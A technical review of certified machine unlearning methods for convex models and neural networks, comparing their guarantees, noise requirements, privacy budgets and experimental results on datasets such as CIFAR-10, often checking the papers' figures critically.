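*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* reports a capacity of about n√α, which doesn't depend on d. Its method continues training the old model on the remaining data and adds noise at the end. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, by Regehr, Kamath and Lowy, finds an error in the accuracy analysis of this method. Their corrected bound on the excess loss after m deletions is about 1/n + (m/n)², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This still gives a capacity of about n√α when 1/n is small, so the main conclusion seems to hold.

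The same bound applies to retraining from scratch. Even retraining loses accuracy in the worst case because someone may delete exactly the points that kept the data balanced. Regehr and colleagues prove that the lowest possible excess loss is roughly

1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d + 2)).

With 1,000 weights and ε = 1, the exponential is 0.998, so no method can reduce the deletion penalty by more than 0.2% compared with retraining. Noise-based unlearning can save time in this setting, but it can't produce a noticeably more accurate model than retraining at any useful ε.

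At ε = 5,000, the penalty would almost disappear, but the guarantee would mean little. The algorithm nearly always returns a model close to the one trained on all the data, including the deleted points. The definition permits this because the retraining procedure can also return such a model, though with extremely small probability.

The paper also improves the bound for the Newton step of Sekhari and others. The noise adds a term proportional to d²m⁴/(ε²n⁴), which exceeds the retraining penalty once dm > εn. With n = 60,000 examples, d = 1,000 weights and ε = 1, that happens at about m = 60 deletions, if we ignore constants.

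*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies models whose number of weights grows in proportion to the number of training examples. It finds that one Newton step isn't enough even for a single deletion, because the noise needed to hide the error corrupts what the model should keep. Deleting m of n examples with t steps requires noise on the order of (m³/n) to the power 2^(t−2). For ten deletions from 10,000 examples, that is 0.32 after one step, 0.1 after two and 0.01 after three. Further steps reduce the noise only if m³ is smaller than n, so with 60,000 examples the result covers at most about 39 deletions.

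### Requests that depend on the published model

People often request deletion after seeing what a model does, for example when an image generator reproduces their photograph. The request then depends on the model, and therefore on the random choices made during training.

Suppose a developer trains a model on data from 100 users drawn at random from 1,000. If five users leave for reasons unrelated to whether they were sampled, there is a 59% chance that none of them was among the 100, in which case the model can stay as it is. But if people can tell from the published model who was in the sample, and only those users ask to leave, every request affects the training data. A guarantee that assumes random removals does not cover this case, however many removals it allows.

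*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta and others, 2021) shows that unlearning guarantees can actually fail when deletion requests depend on the published models. The paper constructs sequences of such requests for variants of SISA, a method that retrains only the models affected by a deletion. These variants match retraining perfectly when requests don't depend on the published models, but after the constructed sequences, their models have a clearly different distribution from retrained ones.

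Their remedy is to publish information only through a differentially private procedure, so that removal requests can depend only slightly on the hidden random choices. A method with guarantees for requests made independently of the model then also has guarantees for requests that respond to it. In their experiments, less noise than the theorem requires was enough to stop their own attacks, though better attacks might still succeed.

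A deterministic certificate that covers every set of k points still holds when people choose the set after seeing the model. So does the guarantee from private training with δ = 0, because its bound applies to every possible model and every set of k points. With δ above zero, the bound may fail for rare models that differ from set to set. Someone who sees the model can look for a set for which the bound fails on that model, so the original δ may no longer be the right failure probability.

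### Noisy fine-tuning for neural networks

Most of these theorems require a convex loss, and methods for neural networks usually require a smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient changes with the weights. The noise in *Rewind-to-Delete*, for example, grows exponentially with this constant. Nobody can calculate a useful value of the constant for most deep networks, and the same is true of PCMU's L.

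*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) avoids the constant by limiting the size of every step. After a removal request, the developer scales the model's weights down if their length exceeds C₀, then trains for a few steps on the remaining data. At each step, they clip the gradient to a length of at most C₁, shrink all the weights slightly and add Gaussian noise. They then train as usual, without noise.

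The proof compares the unlearning run with one that starts from a retrained model. After the scaling, the two starting points are at most 2C₀ apart, whatever the original training did. Both gradients are clipped, so with a learning rate of γ, each step can push the runs apart by at most 2γC₁. Each addition of noise hides part of the distance, and the shrinking reduces it. The proof works for any loss and any number of deleted points, but the developer has to run the unlearning steps after each request.

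The unlearned model also only has to resemble a model retrained with the same noisy steps, which may be much worse than an ordinary retrained model, so the guarantee holds even if the noise makes both models useless.

In the main experiment, Koloskova and colleagues removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10 from a network with 20,000 weights, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The table shows how many passes over the data each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

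| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning with clipped gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning needed 33% fewer passes than retraining to reach 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 44% fewer to reach 40% and 23% fewer to reach 50%. Even 50% is low for this dataset. A second experiment limited unlearning to the last three layers, which sat on top of a ResNet-18 trained on public images. Noisy fine-tuning then reached 85% on CIFAR-10 in nine passes, about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining.

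Private training did far worse on CIFAR-100, never exceeding 20% accuracy in 50 passes, even with a much weaker target of ε = 50. That target covers the deletion of 5,000 images as a group, which leaves only 0.01 for each image. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the result to noise that grows with the square root of the number of deleted points, but by their formula the noise grows at least in proportion to that number.

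The time saved on CIFAR-10 probably doesn't come from the original model. Koloskova and colleagues report one run with 30 noisy steps that each halve the weights, using C₀ = 20, C₁ = 10, a learning rate of 0.01 and noise of 0.25 per weight. After 30 halvings, the contribution of the original weights has shrunk to less than a billionth of its initial size. The clipped gradients contribute a length of at most 0.2, while the accumulated noise has a length of about 41. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore starts from a practically random model. If it learns faster than retraining, the likely reason is a better random starting point, which retraining could use too.

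Those settings also don't seem to give ε = 1. In the worst case the proof allows, they give an ε between 6 and 8, depending on the conversion between privacy measures. Reaching 1 would take at least five times as much noise. The code may scale the noise differently from the printed values.

### Adding the noise one block at a time

*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, by Dolgova and Stich, gives a general reason why such methods struggle to beat retraining. The guarantee of Koloskova and colleagues covers any two starting models, including a random one. If noisy fine-tuning from the trained model reaches a target accuracy 95% of the time, then with ε = 1 the same steps from a random model must reach it at least 86% of the time. Training a random model on the remaining data is retraining, so retraining could have been almost as fast. Dolgova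 and Stich note that the argument is less conclusive if accepting a slightly lower success rate would make retraining much faster.

One approach is to give up the guarantee for arbitrary starting points and replace the limit on the size of the model with Δ, a bound on the distance between the original model and the retrained one. This distance is usually much smaller than the size limit, so less noise is needed.

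They also divide the weights into blocks and add noise to one block at a time. Each weight receives as much noise as before, but the other blocks are undisturbed at each step, and training between steps can partly repair the damage. The privacy losses of the blocks add up, so the developer gives each block an equal share of the total.

On CIFAR-10, ordinary noisy fine-tuning reduced a small vision transformer's accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further training steps did not restore it. With four blocks and ε = 50, accuracy fell to 42% during unlearning and recovered to 89.9%. At ε = 30, it fell to 21% and recovered to 89.3%. The whole procedure took about 91 seconds, including just over two for the noisy steps.

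These values of ε are far too large to give meaningful protection. At ε = 30, an outcome can be ten trillion times as likely after unlearning as after retraining. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the listed ε is 165,000, which rules out practically nothing. The evidence of forgetting comes instead from experiments, in which the method did well. When Dolgova and Stich deleted each CIFAR-10 class in turn, average test accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 85.3% for retraining, and unlearning took 48 seconds instead of 44 minutes. The model misclassified every image of the deleted class, and a membership inference attack classified all of those images as unseen.

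Dolgova and Stich estimate the bound Δ from only ten pairs of training runs. Even if all ten distances fall below the chosen value, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 74% of future distances will. Supporting a failure rate of 0.00001, the δ in most of their experiments, would take about 300,000 pairs. They acknowledge that the certificate is conditional on Δ and say that a developer should estimate Δ again when the kind of deletion changes substantially, so a value measured on random removals would not cover the removal of a class.

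Δ has a provable bound for some losses. If the loss is strongly convex, each step on the same data brings the two runs closer together, and only batches that contain deleted points push them apart. No general bound is available for deep networks.

### Biased deletions

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) studies deletion requests that cluster in one group or topic. Granting them changes the distribution of the remaining data, so the retrained model is further from the original and a single Newton step approximates it poorly. The error bound grows, and the developer has to add more noise.

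The linear Newton method of Guo and colleagues doesn't assume random deletions, because its definition of removal covers every dataset and every removed point. The claim that existing Newton methods make this assumption is therefore too strong. Biased deletions can increase the method's noise but don't invalidate its certificate.

Guo and Cao take several smaller Newton steps and restrict each to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional network and biased deletions, their method reached 73.6% accuracy, 3.2 points below its retrained model. An earlier Newton method reached 69.2%, 9.3 points below its own retrained model. Part of the difference between these gaps comes from the baselines, since the two retrained models differed by 1.6 points. On MNIST, the gaps were 1.4 and 4.2 points, respectively.

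The certificate requires the loss to curve upwards throughout the region that the method explores. A large enough penalty on the weights can ensure this, but the certificate then compares the model with the minimum of the penalised loss in that region, and a neural network retrained from new random weights could end up elsewhere. The method also uses an estimate of how fast the gradient changes, whereas a proof needs an upper limit.

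### A separate allowance for each federated client

*SIFU*, by Fraboni and others, gives each client in federated learning a separate removal budget. After every round, the server updates a bound for each client on how far the current model could be from one trained without that client.

The allowance depends on the noise σ that the server will add when someone leaves:

allowance = εσ / √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

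With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and σ = 0.1, the allowance is 0.0206. When a client asks for removal, the server returns to the latest saved model for which that client's bound was within the allowance, adds the noise to it, and continues training with the other clients.

Suppose a client adds 0.004 to its bound in every round and the allowance is 0.02. If the loss is convex and earlier differences stay the same size, the client uses up the allowance after five rounds. For a removal request after round 200, the server then has to go back to round 5 and repeat nearly all the training. If earlier differences shrink by 20% per round, as they can with a strongly convex loss, the bound never exceeds 0.02, so the server can keep the latest model and only add noise. For neural networks, the bound may grow so fast that the server has to go back almost to the start.

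This limit applies to each client's influence, so it doesn't translate into a fixed number of clients who can leave. A client with little or very typical data approaches the limit slowly, while an unusual one may exceed it in the first round. The server also has to store a model from every round to which it might return, and recalculate the bounds for the new training history after each removal.

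### Bounding every reachable model without noise

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues' abstract gradient training gives a guarantee that needs no noise or ε and has no chance of failure. It tracks a lower and an upper limit for every weight rather than following one training run. Retraining after removing any k or fewer points must produce weights within these limits, provided the initial weights and data order stay the same.

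At each step, the method bounds the gradient of every example over all currently possible weights. It then calculates how far the average gradient could move in either direction if up to k examples were missing from the batch, and widens the limits accordingly. Nobody knows which batches the deleted points will be in, so the calculation must allow for k missing points in every batch.

After training, the developer checks whether all weights within the limits give the same label for a test input. If they do, that prediction stays the same after any k removals, even if people choose the removals after seeing the model. The same limits apply to every query, so the developer can certify new predictions without retraining.

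However, the limits widen quickly. If a batch of 500 has gradients for some weight that average zero but include several values as large as 1 and −1, removing five points can move the average by about 0.01 in either direction. With a learning rate of 0.05 and 120 updates in one pass over the data, this alone makes the interval for that weight about 0.12 wide. A full run of 120 passes would make it 14.5 wide.

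The intervals also widen when no data is missing, because the calculation treats a weight and its gradient as if they could vary separately. For the loss w²/2, whose gradient is w, two ordinary training runs with a learning rate of 0.05 get 5% closer at every step. The interval calculation has to combine the largest weight with the smallest gradient, and the smallest weight with the largest gradient, so the interval gets 5% wider instead. After 100 steps, two runs that started 0.02 apart are about 0.0001 apart, but the interval has grown from 0.02 to 2.6.

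This fits the loose poisoning bounds that Mohgaonkar and colleagues found. Large batches help because one missing point matters less. Smaller learning rates and fewer updates also help. The method is therefore best suited to small networks, or to a final layer trained briefly on fixed features.
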